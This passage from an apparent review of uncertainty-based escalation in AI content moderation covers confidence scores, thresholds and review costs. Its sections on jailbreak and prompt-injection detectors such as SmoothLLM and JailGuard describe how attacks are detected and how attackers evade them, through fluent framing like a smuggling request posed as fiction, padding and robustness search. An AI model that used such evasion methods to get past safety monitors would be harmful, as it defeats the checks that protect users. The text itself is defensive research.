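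The closest evidence is mixed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a model that picks the best of several answers. Rotating the order of four answers changed the model's choice on 13 of 100 prompts, and its average confidence was below 0.56 on each of those 13. A team could have found those cases from the low confidence, without changing the order. But the guard models in Pinneri and Louizos's test often changed their verdicts after rewording even when they were confident that a response was unsafe. Either the rewording exposed a problem that the confidence scores didn't show, or it made the responses less harmful.

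Yadav came close to a direct test but varied the question instead of the comment, and measured disagreement among human raters instead of error. Questions about types of toxicity, such as threats and insults, identified disputed comments far better than questions about whether a comment was sarcastic, used coded language or targeted a person, which reached an AUROC of only 0.52. The toxicity questions also dropped to 0.52 on a hate-speech dataset from another platform. The choice of rewordings may matter as much as the choice of questions did, since a change unrelated to what makes a post difficult is unlikely to reveal the difficulty.

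### Softened insults, quoted slurs and polite prejudice

A rewording that softens an insult can change the right label, as when "a brainless clown" becomes "he makes poor decisions". Pinneri and Louizos give an example in which the rewording is harsher than the original. Llama Guard 3 8B gave a safety score of 0.50 to a formal statement that some people must return to their national jurisdictions, but 0.02 to a version with the familiar taunt that they should go back to their own country. Pinneri and Louizos present this as inconsistency, but many moderators would treat the two sentences differently.

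The share of flips caused by a change in meaning depends on the material. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's test on chest X-rays, rewordings that reversed a question or changed what it asked accounted for only 10 of 114 flips. Unlike questions about X-rays, many moderation decisions depend on tone.

Quoted slurs are harder, because the same edit can reveal a wrong verdict on one post and make a correct verdict on another look doubtful. Suppose a woman writes that a stranger shouted a slur at her on the bus, and a guard model wrongly flags her post because she quotes the word. If every rewording keeps the slur, the model flags them all and its mistake looks stable. If a rewording says only that the stranger "used a slur", the model may pass it, and the flip correctly points to the mistake. But if a post uses the slur as an attack, replacing the word removes the violation, so the model would be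 right to flag the original and pass the rewording. The spread could be identical for the two posts, and a reviewer would have to read the originals to tell them apart.

Rewording may not change the verdict on a prejudiced statement that contains no offensive words, because there is no slur to remove. One item in Hu's benchmark says that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. OLMo-2-7B did not flag it, but Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B did, so a second model would have exposed the error. Hu did not reword the item, so we don't know whether OLMo-2-7B's verdict would have changed.

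Pinneri and Louizos give an example where the verdict stayed the same after rewording. Llama Guard 3 8B gave a safety score of 0.94 to a claim that women skip computer science because it is hard and not worth the effort, and 0.90 to a version in slang. A reviewer who read only the posts whose verdicts flipped would have missed this one. After consistency training, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.40, so the model flagged both versions, although the gap between them was still 0.04.

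## Unstable responses as a sign of an attack or an anomaly

Disagreement can also make an input suspicious, whether or not any verdict on it is wrong. This signal is usually used to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce content its safety training should block. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model has to process, such as a CV or a web page.

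The premise is that an attack, unlike an ordinary request, depends on its exact wording. Some attackers use an automatic search to find a string of odd characters that makes a model comply with a forbidden request. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), changing a small share of those characters often cuts the attack's success rate more than tenfold. An ordinary question, such as one about red wine, still gets a relevant answer if it contains a few typos.

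### Voting over variants and measuring their divergence

*SmoothLLM* (2023) uses this fragility as a defence. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and runs the model on all of them. Let $\mathrm{JB}(R_j)$ be 1 if response $j$ complies with the attack and 0 otherwise. The vote is

$$V = \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{JB}(R_j) > \gamma\right]$$

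where $\gamma$ is normally 1/2. The user then gets one of the responses from the majority side. If five of eight altered copies lead to a refusal, the user gets a refusal, but if only one does, the user gets the harmful answer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JAILGUARD*, measure how far the responses diverge instead. Their detector, JailGuard, works as follows:

1. Make eight variants of the prompt. On average, about half get extra "[Mask]" strings, mostly in the three sentences with the most repeated words, because attack templates tend to repeat themselves. The others get random punctuation or a translation into another language and back.
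2. Run the target model on every variant and turn each response into a vector by averaging its word vectors.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ of every pair of responses. Divide each row of the resulting table by its sum, so that row $i$ becomes a distribution $Q_i$.
4. Compare every two rows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k)\ln\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

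5. Raise an alarm if any $D_{ij}$ reaches 0.02, or 0.025 for images. Raise one too if every response contains a refusal phrase, since an attack that fails every time would otherwise look stable.

A single odd response can be enough to trigger an alarm in JailGuard. Suppose seven responses are identical and the eighth is a refusal. If the refusal has a similarity of 0.7 to the others, the largest divergence is 0.031 and JailGuard raises an alarm. At a similarity of 0.8, the largest divergence is 0.012 and the prompt passes.

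### What JailGuard caught in its first tests

The text test used GPT-3.5 Turbo, 6,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 attacks that had already worked on that model. Half of the attacks were jailbreaks and half were injections. The published precision and recall imply these rates:

| Method | Attacks caught | False alarms on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| JailGuard's variants with a vote on refusal phrases | 41.8% | 4.8% |
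| SmoothLLM, most accurate version | 45.0% | 6.1% |
| Asking a language model whether the prompt is an attack | 87.8% | 37.6% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 99.4% | 94.2% |

Replacing the divergence measure with a vote halved the share of attacks caught but also cut false alarms by about two thirds, so the comparison doesn't show which is better at the same false-alarm rate. Part of the gap comes from the vote's reliance on refusal phrases, because a failed injection usually produces an ordinary answer with no refusal. A vote that recognised those failures might have done better.

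JailGuard's figures may also be optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mix of alterations using 70% of the data and then reported results on all of it. On image inputs to MiniGPT-4, an early open model, JailGuard caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 21% of ordinary inputs.

Checking one text prompt takes eight responses and costs about $0.01 at GPT-3.5 prices, so a service with a million prompts would pay about $10,000 a day if it received them daily. The check adds one or two seconds if the eight responses run in parallel. More variants catch more attacks, but they also give an ordinary prompt more chances to produce an unusual answer. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, recall rose from 66% with 2 variants to 100% with 32, while accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 variants for most kinds of alteration.

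Many of the false alarms that occurred with every individual kind of alteration came from open-ended requests. For example, a model asked to suggest names for a Telegram group gives different names each time, even when the prompt is unaltered. Weng and colleagues' test of safety judges reruns the unaltered prompt to subtract this ordinary variation, but JailGuard doesn't.

### Attacks in fluent prose

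An attack written in ordinary language does not depend on a fragile string that character changes could break. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, review several methods for producing such attacks, including some in which one language model keeps revising a prompt according to how the target responds. They note that filters for unnatural text work only against attacks with unreadable strings. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) similarly describes character changes as effective against strings of odd characters but only moderately effective against attacks that work through the whole prompt. Character changes also make the model's ordinary answers worse.

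Large enough alterations can still expose fluent attacks. In JailGuard's tests, replacing words with synonyms exposed 97% of one family of attacks that a language model had written and refined, but it also raised false alarms on 28% of ordinary prompts. Some fluent attacks went undetected under every alteration. In one, the attacker presented a question about smuggling as research for a short story, and the target model treated the altered versions as harmless too.

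Newer models have changed the comparison more than newer attacks have. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) ran JailGuard with its original thresholds on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. They also asked that model and GPT-4.1 mini directly whether each input was an attack.

| | JailGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite asked directly | GPT-4.1 mini asked directly |
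|---|---|---|---|
| Text jailbreaks missed | 12% | 4% | 7% |
| Text injections missed | 80% | 8% | 1% |
| Image jailbreaks missed | 61% | 38% | 33% |
| Image injections missed | 44% | 75% | 23% |
| False alarms, text | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms, images | 13% | 0% | 0.2% |

On text, asking the model one direct question did better in every respect than JailGuard's eight variants. JailGuard beat asking the same model directly only on injections in images, and it took a median of about 13 seconds per input. In the first tests, asking GPT-3.5 directly had produced far too many false alarms to be practical, so much of JailGuard's original advantage may have come from being compared with a weak method. JailGuard might do better if its thresholds were fitted to Gemini, as Azov and colleagues did for most of the other detectors they tested.

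The 80% miss rate on text injections has two possible causes. A plainly worded injection may work in every variant, or Gemini may ignore it in every variant. The responses are stable in both cases, and the test counts both as misses because its labels don't depend on whether an attack succeeds. A platform that cares only about successful attacks would lose nothing in the second case. The better result on text jailbreaks is also ambiguous. Those prompts come from a benchmark of forbidden questions, and if Gemini refused all eight variants of a question, the refusal rule would have flagged the question even if the responses didn't diverge.

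There is little evidence on the strongest current models. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) still uses SmoothLLM as a baseline, but its experiments are on open models from 2023 and 2024.

Few of these tests involve an attacker who tries to keep the responses stable. Zhang and colleagues tested one who pads an attack with harmless, repetitive text to draw the "[Mask]" strings away from the important sentences. Detection fell only from 90% to 84% in the worse of two cases. An attacker could more directly search for attacks that still work after alteration, much as the simulated attacker in Kalita and Singh's image tests defeated their consistency check.

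### Uncertain scenes from home cameras

Some abnormal events involve no attacker. In *ALARM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for home security cameras that sends uncertain videos to a second decision-maker, such as a person. Five commercial models each describe a video, reason about whether it is abnormal and give a first verdict. Each model then reconsiders its verdict using rules written by experts, for example that a young child outside alone is abnormal. The system's verdict is the majority of the five final verdicts.

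ALARM's uncertainty score is a weighted sum with one part for each stage:

$$S = \alpha_1 S_{\text{data}} + \alpha_2 S_{\text{task}} + \alpha_3 S_{\text{ref}}$$

The first part, $S_{\text{data}}$, compares the five descriptions in pairs, which gives ten similarities per video. ALARM learns the common patterns among those ten numbers from training videos and measures how badly a new video fits them. The second part, $S_{\text{task}}$, applies the same procedure to the models' reasoning. It takes the average misfit when the possible first verdicts are considered separately and subtracts the misfit of the reasoning as a whole. The third part, $S_{\text{ref}}$, is the average predicted chance that a model will change its first verdict when it reconsiders. The researchers chose the weights that gave the best accuracy in cross-validation.

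The first part measures disagreement indirectly. Five models that all describe a video differently could get a low score, because ten equally low pairwise similarities can fit a learned pattern as well as ten equally high ones. An odd pattern, such as one model disagreeing with the other four, is easier to detect this way.

The researchers tested ALARM on 1,203 videos, of which 649 were abnormal. After the most uncertain 5% were removed, the majority verdict was right on 84.3% of the rest, compared with 81.6% after removing 5% at random. This means that roughly 42 of the 60 or so removed videos (about 70%) had wrong verdicts, compared with about 11 in a random selection. Using a rival score based on the probability of each label to choose which videos to remove gave an accuracy of 83.5%, which implies about 33 errors among the 60. Combining the three stages therefore removed about nine more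 errors than the rival score, a small gain to justify a more complicated system.

Uncertainty explains less of the larger published gain, which was 7.75 percentage points over an earlier method. A baseline that removed videos at random was already five points above that method, and random removal doesn't change the expected accuracy on the remaining videos. Most of the gain must therefore come from other differences, probably including the majority vote.

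### Why random escalation can help

No person reviewed any videos in that test, so the figures cover only what the models kept. Adding a reviewer changes the calculation. If the models have an error rate $e$, the reviewer has an error rate $\delta$ and a random share $r$ goes to the reviewer, the combined error rate is

$$(1-r)e + r\delta = e - r(e-\delta)$$

Random escalation lowers the error rate whenever the reviewer is more accurate than the models, because each escalated item gets a better decision on average. With $e = 18.4\%$, $\delta = 5\%$ and $r = 5\%$, it lowers the error rate to 17.7%, while ALARM's selection would lower it to 15.1%. This difference of −2.6 percentage points equals the covariance between the chance that the models are wrong about an item and whether they keep it. A useful score makes the covariance negative because the models then keep the items they tend to get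 right.

The proof assumes that the reviewer's accuracy doesn't depend on the score. This is doubtful here, because the dataset includes 91 videos that people also found hard to judge, and a good uncertainty score is likely to select some of them. If the reviewer were wrong on 30% of the videos that ALARM escalated, the combined error rate would be 16.4%. That is still lower than the rate with random escalation and a reviewer who is wrong on 5% of videos, but more than a third of the improvement would be lost.

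### Monitors that age

A detector's error rates also change as attackers change their methods. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month and left it unchanged, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They simulated the timing of many attacks from votes on a website that collected jailbreaks, so the speed of this increase is only approximate.

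Retraining the classifier every week on its own verdicts repaired the damage. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the retrained classifier caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as with weekly human labels, compared with 95.8% without retraining. When retrained on only the most uncertain half of the data, it caught 97.8% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, slightly fewer than without any retraining. The classifier's own labels are probably least reliable on those prompts, so a team that selects uncertain items for retraining should have people label them.

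Self-training works only while attacks change gradually. On two families of automated attacks absent from the data, the retrained classifier caught 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful responses. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second detector that looks for attacks that keep working when the request changes, instead of fragile ones. When a response is harmful, a language model separates the forbidden request from the text around it. The detector then inserts ten other forbidden requests into that text and raises an alarm if the responses contain at least five kinds of harm. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks.

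This test suits jailbreaks that people share and reuse, because these jailbreaks have to work with many requests. Such a jailbreak can stop working when someone rewords it, even though it still works when the request changes, so the two kinds of alteration can complement each other.

### One attack in 10,000 inputs

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary inputs. In a million inputs, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 ordinary inputs, or about 111 false alarms for each attack it catches. At one minute per alarm, people would need about 168 hours of review to find those 90 attacks.

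In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, and the detection and false-alarm rates are $d$ and $f$, then

$$\text{false alarms per attack caught} = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{d\,\pi}$$

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Catching every attack instead of 90% would lower the number of false alarms per attack caught only from 111 to 100, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to 11. Rates that low are possible. On one set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for its own detector and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. But raising the threshold to reach a low rate works only if scores still differ near the top of the range, and the scores of guard models that reason before giving a verdict often don't.

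Attacks may make up more than one in 10,000 prompts in real traffic. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, or one in 365. They looked only at prompts that had led one model to a toxic response, so they may have missed some jailbreaks. The table gives the number of false alarms per attack caught at both rates.

| Detector | One attack in 10,000 | One attack in 365 |
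|---|---|---|
| JailGuard on GPT-3.5 (86.1% caught, 13.8% false alarms) | 1,600 | 58 |
| The example above (90% caught, 1% false alarms) | 111 | 4 |
| Classifier retrained weekly (99.7% caught, 0.1% false alarms) | 10 | 0.4 |

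## Choosing which cases go to a person

A moderation team with a fixed number of reviewers needs one ordered list of cases, so it has to choose a score or combine several. The most direct comparison of these scores on moderation data comes from Safety-Flag, the benchmark Hu published in July 2026.

### Three signals on the same items

Safety-Flag contains 198 to 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, about 1,400 in all, including chatbot prompts, answers to prompts, dialogue, descriptions of actions and statements about social groups. About half of the items from each dataset are harmful, so a model can't score well by flagging everything or nothing. Hu converted each dataset's own labels to "flag" or "do not flag". Two newer models relabelled 150 of the items without seeing these labels, and their labels mostly matched.

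Six open general-purpose models judged every item. Hu sorted each model's verdicts three ways: by logit confidence, by stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 10, and by agreement among five generated answers. The table gives the AURC of each order, where lower is better, and the model's error rate, which is the AURC a random order would have on average.

| Model | Error rate | Logit confidence | Stated confidence | Agreement over five answers |
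|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

Logit confidence did best for all six models. Stated confidence came second for five and nearly tied with agreement for OLMo. Agreement was only a little better than random order. For Qwen2.5-32B, a perfect order would have an AURC of about 0.010. Logit confidence gets 70% of the way from the random AURC to the perfect one, compared with 55% for stated confidence and 17% for agreement.

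Agreement probably did so badly because the models were very overconfident. Their average confidence was 94%, but their accuracy was only 74%. At that level of confidence, five samples nearly always match, so most items are tied.

Having people review the least confident verdicts catches a much larger share of errors for some models than for others. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate is 13.6% across all its verdicts. It falls to 7.3% on the verdicts that remain after people review the least confident fifth, and to 4.4% after they review the least confident half. These figures imply that 39% of the verdicts in the first fifth were wrong, compared with 12% of those in the next three-tenths. Reviewing the least confident half catches 84% of this model's errors and 62% of OLMo's, while reviewing a random half would catch 50%.

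Hu also ran four guard models, leaving out the moral judgements because guard models aren't built to detect them. With logit confidence, the guard models' AURC ranged from 0.069 for WildGuard to 0.174 for ShieldGemma, compared with an average of 0.140 for the general-purpose models. The comparison of the three signals covers only the general-purpose models and doesn't include spread across rewordings. Hu reworded the instruction only to see whether a model's main type of error changed.

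The six models date from 2023 and 2024, and the order of the signals may differ for newer ones. *VERDI* (2026) tested models that check claims and summaries and return their verdicts in a structured data format. Between 99.4% and 100% of the token probabilities were above 0.999, so logit confidence was almost constant. *VERDI* instead derives confidence from the reasoning the model writes in the same call. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the usual preference for token probabilities no longer always holds, and that its method for eliciting stated confidence improved calibration on three benchmarks. Neither paper is about moderation, but a team using a recent commercial model should test stated confidence before assuming Hu's order applies.

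### Simulated annotators

One method that makes several calls did clearly beat plain logit confidence. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, studied models that compare two chatbot answers or two summaries and predict which one most people prefer. Their method imitates a group of human annotators:

1. Collect a few past judgements from each of several people. They usually used five judgements from each of five people.
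2. Ask the model about the new pair once per person, each time with that person's judgements in the prompt as examples.
3. Average the probabilities the model gives each option. The option with the higher average is the verdict, and its average is the confidence.

| Model and task | AUROC, logit confidence | AUROC, simulated annotators | ECE, logit confidence | ECE, simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
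| GPT-4-turbo, chatbot answers | 0.642 | 0.723 | 21.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo, summaries | 0.731 | 0.755 | 19.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, chatbot answers | 0.581 | 0.632 | 29.3% | 5.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, summaries | 0.653 | 0.704 | 22.8% | 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B, chatbot answers | 0.457 | 0.632 | 37.4% | 7.5% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 0.613 | 0.654 | 30.6% | 10.3% |

Calibration and error ranking improved in every row. Verdict accuracy also improved, most for Mistral-7B on chatbot answers, where it rose from 61.8% to 68.4%.

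Jung and colleagues compute confidence by averaging the simulated annotators' probabilities, not by counting votes, although they describe it as an agreement ratio. The score therefore falls when annotators disagree, and also when they agree on an answer but give it only a moderate probability. If all five give the same answer a probability of 0.60, the vote is unanimous but the confidence is 0.60. If four give it 0.95 and one gives it 0.05, the confidence is 0.77.

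Much of the improvement doesn't depend on imitating anyone. When Jung and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, GPT-4-turbo's ECE still fell from 21.7% to 11.3% on chatbot answers and from 19.6% to 7.9% on summaries. For error ranking, random labels gave most of the gain on chatbot answers (0.705) but almost none on summaries (0.734).

A second result suggests that making several calls matters less than the examples in the prompt. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement with people on chatbot answers and measured the share of pairs the models could judge while meeting it. Coverage was 60.9% with one simulated annotator, where there are no other predictions to average or compare, and 63.2% with five, at more than four times the cost.

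*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the cleanest test of averaging against counting votes. They showed a model the same two answers in both orders, then compared checking whether the two verdicts matched with averaging the two probabilities. Averaging gave better calibration and better error ranking in every combination of model and dataset. Matching has only two possible values, so it leaves large groups of cases tied. Kalita and Singh found the same advantage when averaging predictions across altered photographs.

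Whether even averaging helps depends on how often a model changes its verdict while confident. *JEV-as-a-Judge* also showed pairs in both orders to general-purpose models that wrote out their probabilities and to JEV, a commercial service that returns label probabilities without any text.

| Model | Flips that occurred at a confidence of 0.9 or more | AUROC, one order | AUROC, average of both orders |
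|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 3% | 0.863 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 0.817 | 0.905 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70% | 0.692 | 0.833 |

JEV almost never changed its answer when it was confident, and a second call did not improve its error ranking. The other two often changed their answers when confident, and a second call improved their rankings a lot. That gain is over their stated probabilities. The test did not use their logits, so it doesn't show that a second call would improve on those.

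### Thresholds with a guarantee

Whatever score a team uses, it has to choose a threshold for sending cases to a person. Jung and colleagues choose the threshold so that the error rate on the accepted cases stays below a limit $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They start from a very high threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they count the labelled cases above the threshold and the errors among them, and use these counts to compute an upper bound on the error rate. The bound is the highest true error rate at which they would have probability $\delta$ of seeing no more errors than they counted. They stop before the bound goes above $\alpha$.

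Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10% and 100 labelled cases lie above the threshold. At most five errors are acceptable, because a model with a true error rate of 10% would make five or fewer 6% of the time, but six or fewer 12% of the time, which is more than $\delta$ allows.

Badshah and colleagues give a looser guarantee that holds on average over possible calibration sets. With $n$ accepted cases, they allow at most $\alpha n - 1$ errors, which here is nine. Their thresholds let the model judge more cases, but a team that draws a calibration set with unusually few errors could have an error rate above 10% without knowing it.

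Without any such correction, the limit often fails to hold. In Jung and colleagues' test on summaries with GPT-4-turbo, a threshold that met the 90% target on the calibration data met it on new data in only 47.5% of runs. Their own method met it in 90.8% of runs, using a cascade in which cheap models judge first and pass doubtful pairs to stronger ones. On chatbot answers, with the 85% target and five simulated annotators, GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the judgements. The cascade declined to judge 36.8% of the pairs, which would be left for people.

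The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but a poor score sends more cases to people. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, and a threshold chosen on one kind of material can be badly wrong for another. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, uncertain cases went to GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model. Staying within half a percentage point of that model's accuracy required escalating none of the cases on one dataset and 90% on another. With about 100 labelled cases, choosing the threshold from measured accuracy alone carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Using a lower confidence bound instead cut the risk to about 5%.

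### When a review is worth its cost

An accuracy target doesn't say what a review is worth. Let $e$ be the chance that a verdict is wrong, $c_e$ the cost of an error and $c_r$ the cost of a review. Acting on the verdict costs $e\,c_e$ on average. If the reviewer is always right, a review costs $c_r$ and nothing more. The team should therefore escalate when

$$e\,c_e > c_r \quad\text{or}\quad e > \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

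Under Chow's rule, a person should review a verdict when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs $10 and a review costs $0.50, that threshold is 5%. For a calibrated model with two labels, this means reviewing verdicts with a confidence below 0.95. Such a model's chance of error never exceeds 50%, so a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile.

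The two kinds of error usually have different costs, and then confidence alone is the wrong score. Let $p$ be the probability that a post is harmful, $c_m$ the cost of leaving up a harmful post and $c_f$ the cost of removing a harmless one. Leaving the post up costs $p\,c_m$ on average, and removing it costs $(1-p)\,c_f$. A review pays when both are above $c_r$:

$$\frac{c_r}{c_m} < p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_f}$$

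If a review costs $0.50, a missed harmful post costs $10 and a wrongful removal costs $2, people should review every post whose probability $p$ of being harmful is between 0.05 and 0.75. A post with $p = 0.07$ therefore goes to a person and one with $p = 0.80$ doesn't, even though the model is more confident about the first (93% that it is harmless) than the second (80% that it is harmful).

These thresholds need calibrated confidence. A team that used the raw confidence of Hu's models would review far too little.

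Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, proposed a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing what an error or a review costs. People review the least certain posts first and stop when the model is no more likely to have misclassified the next post than a randomly chosen one. If the model misclassifies 6% of posts, they stop when the chance of error has fallen to 6%. Under the cost rule, that is the right place to stop only if an error costs about 17 times as much as a review.

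### A learned predictor and its cost formula

A team can also combine several signals into one estimate of $e$. In January 2026, Bachar and colleagues trained a small linear model to predict whether a moderation verdict is right. Its inputs all come from one pass of the language model: the token probabilities and scores derived from them, the stated confidence, and whether the language model answered that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive.

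They tested it on texts from the OpenAI Moderation set and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The table compares its AUROC for finding wrong verdicts with the best AUROC among top probability, margin and entropy.

| Model | Texts, best single score | Texts, combined | Videos, best single score | Videos, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
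| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| gpt-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |

On texts, the combination helped most where the single scores were weakest, and it barely helped gpt-4o. On videos, it did worse than the best single score for three of these four models. The video training set had only about 800 examples, so the linear model may have fit patterns that did not hold in the test data.

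Bachar and colleagues also report large savings, but their cost formula counts each caught error twice. Suppose people review $R$ verdicts, of which $C$ are wrong, and $M$ wrong verdicts get past them. The total cost is

$$c_e M + c_r R$$

In the same notation, the published formula comes to

$$c_e M + c_r R - c_e C$$

The formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because catching an error already removes it from $M$ and the last term then subtracts its cost again. That term would belong in a calculation of savings compared with trusting every verdict, but such a calculation would leave out $c_e M$. The double counting makes a review look worthwhile when the chance of error is above $c_r/(2c_e)$, half the correct threshold. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error, so their formula favours review when the chance of error is above 32%,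 but the threshold should be 64%.

The published figures allow an approximate recalculation. Trusting every verdict cost $127 for 150 errors, or about $0.85 per error, which puts the cost of a review at about $0.54. For gpt-4o-mini, the combined predictor escalated 148 verdicts at a reported cost of $38, which implies that about 100 of them were wrong. With each error counted once, the 50 missed errors cost $42 and the reviews cost $80, or about $122 in total. This is about 4% less than the cost of trusting every verdict, whereas the reported costs give a saving of 70%.

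For four of the seven models tested on texts, the corrected total is well above $127. With gpt-4.1-mini, for example, a little over half of the 212 escalated verdicts were wrong, but 64% had to be wrong for review to break even, so at these prices the platform would have done better to review nothing.

The ranking for gpt-4o-mini is still better after the correction. Using the margin alone, the team would have reviewed 331 verdicts to catch about as many errors as the combined predictor caught with 148. The saving would also be substantial if reviews were cheaper. If a review cost 0.4 times as much as an error, the total for gpt-4o-mini would be about $92. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on customers lost to the business, so for a platform that also counts harm to users, reviews could easily be that cheap relative to errors.

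They took one answer per case at temperature 0, so they tested neither sampling nor rewording. Their results don't show whether spread would have improved the combination.

### Separating ignorance from human disagreement

The estimate of $e$ measures how likely a verdict is to be wrong, but not whether another human label would resolve the uncertainty. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tries to separate what a model doesn't know from what people disagree about. The model predicts how a group of people would divide over an item. A regression on existing labels then estimates how many human labels that prediction is worth. If the prediction is worth five labels and the team already has ten, the total evidence is 15 labels.

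Write $m$ for the current estimate of how people divide and $p$ for the true division. The entropy of the estimate splits into two parts:

$$H(m) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{expected human disagreement}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{what one more label would teach}}$$

Two posts can both have an evenly split estimate, and so an entropy of 1 bit, with different amounts of evidence behind it. Suppose the first has no human labels, only a prediction that counts as much as five labels, and the second has the same prediction plus ten human labels, five on each side. In Lail's model, one more label reduces the expected squared error about seven times as much on the first post, because its total evidence is equivalent to 5 labels, compared with 15 for the second.

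Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Each method selected a tenth of the pairs to receive extra labels, and its score was how much the extra labels improved the estimates.

| How the pairs were chosen | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Model's ignorance ($I$) | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Total entropy | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

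Entropy and stated confidence did no better than chance. Ranking by ignorance and simply choosing the pairs with the fewest labels both did much better, and the small difference between them could easily be noise. The regression had given nearly every prediction the same weight, so the ignorance score mostly reflected the number of labels. The comparison Lail had planned in advance, between entropy and a related score, was inconclusive.

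That limits the method's use for new posts, which have no labels. Their evidence is therefore about equal, unless the regression can identify the kinds of post the model has learned well. With equal evidence, ranking by ignorance is nearly the same as ranking by entropy. The method looks more useful for appeals and other cases that people have already reviewed.

In another experiment, Lail gave gpt-5.6-terra a written description of loaded three-sided dice and asked it, in three wordings, to predict how they would fall. Lail knew the true odds.

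| Description | Error of the prediction (0 to 2) | Spread across three wordings | Stated confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 0.0002 | 91 |
| Strong information | 0.007 | 0.0006 | 15 |

When the model had no information about how the dice were loaded, it predicted even odds in every wording, so its predictions were stable but far from the truth. Spread was slightly higher when the model was almost exactly right. Predicting loaded dice is very different from moderation, but the result shows that rewording can't reveal when a model lacks information if it gives the same default answer each time.

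### The price of extra calls

Extra calls compete with reviews for the same money. Suppose a platform handles a million posts a day and has people review the 20,000 with the lowest confidence. Those posts need no extra calls, because a person will read them anyway. Spread can add errors to the catch only among the other 980,000, which are 98% of the traffic. If each of them gets $K$ extra calls at a price of $c_k$ per call, the money would pay for

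$$\frac{980{,}000 \times K \times c_k}{c_r}$$

more reviews. The table uses five extra calls, the $0.54 per review implied by Bachar and colleagues' figures, and the prices that *JEV-as-a-Judge* measured for a single judgement.

| Model | Price of 1,000 calls | Five extra calls for 980,000 posts | Reviews for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | $0.044 | $216 | 400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | $1,911 | 3,500 |
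| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | $59,700 | 110,500 |

With GPT-4.1 mini, the team could review 3,500 more posts just above its threshold. If one in five of them is misclassified, that would catch 700 more errors. To match this, the extra calls would have to improve the list of 20,000 without making it longer, so each confident post added because of its spread would have to replace a less confident one. If 40% of the added posts and 20% of the posts they replace are misclassified, each swap catches 0.2 more errors on average. The team would need 3,500 such swaps a day to break even.

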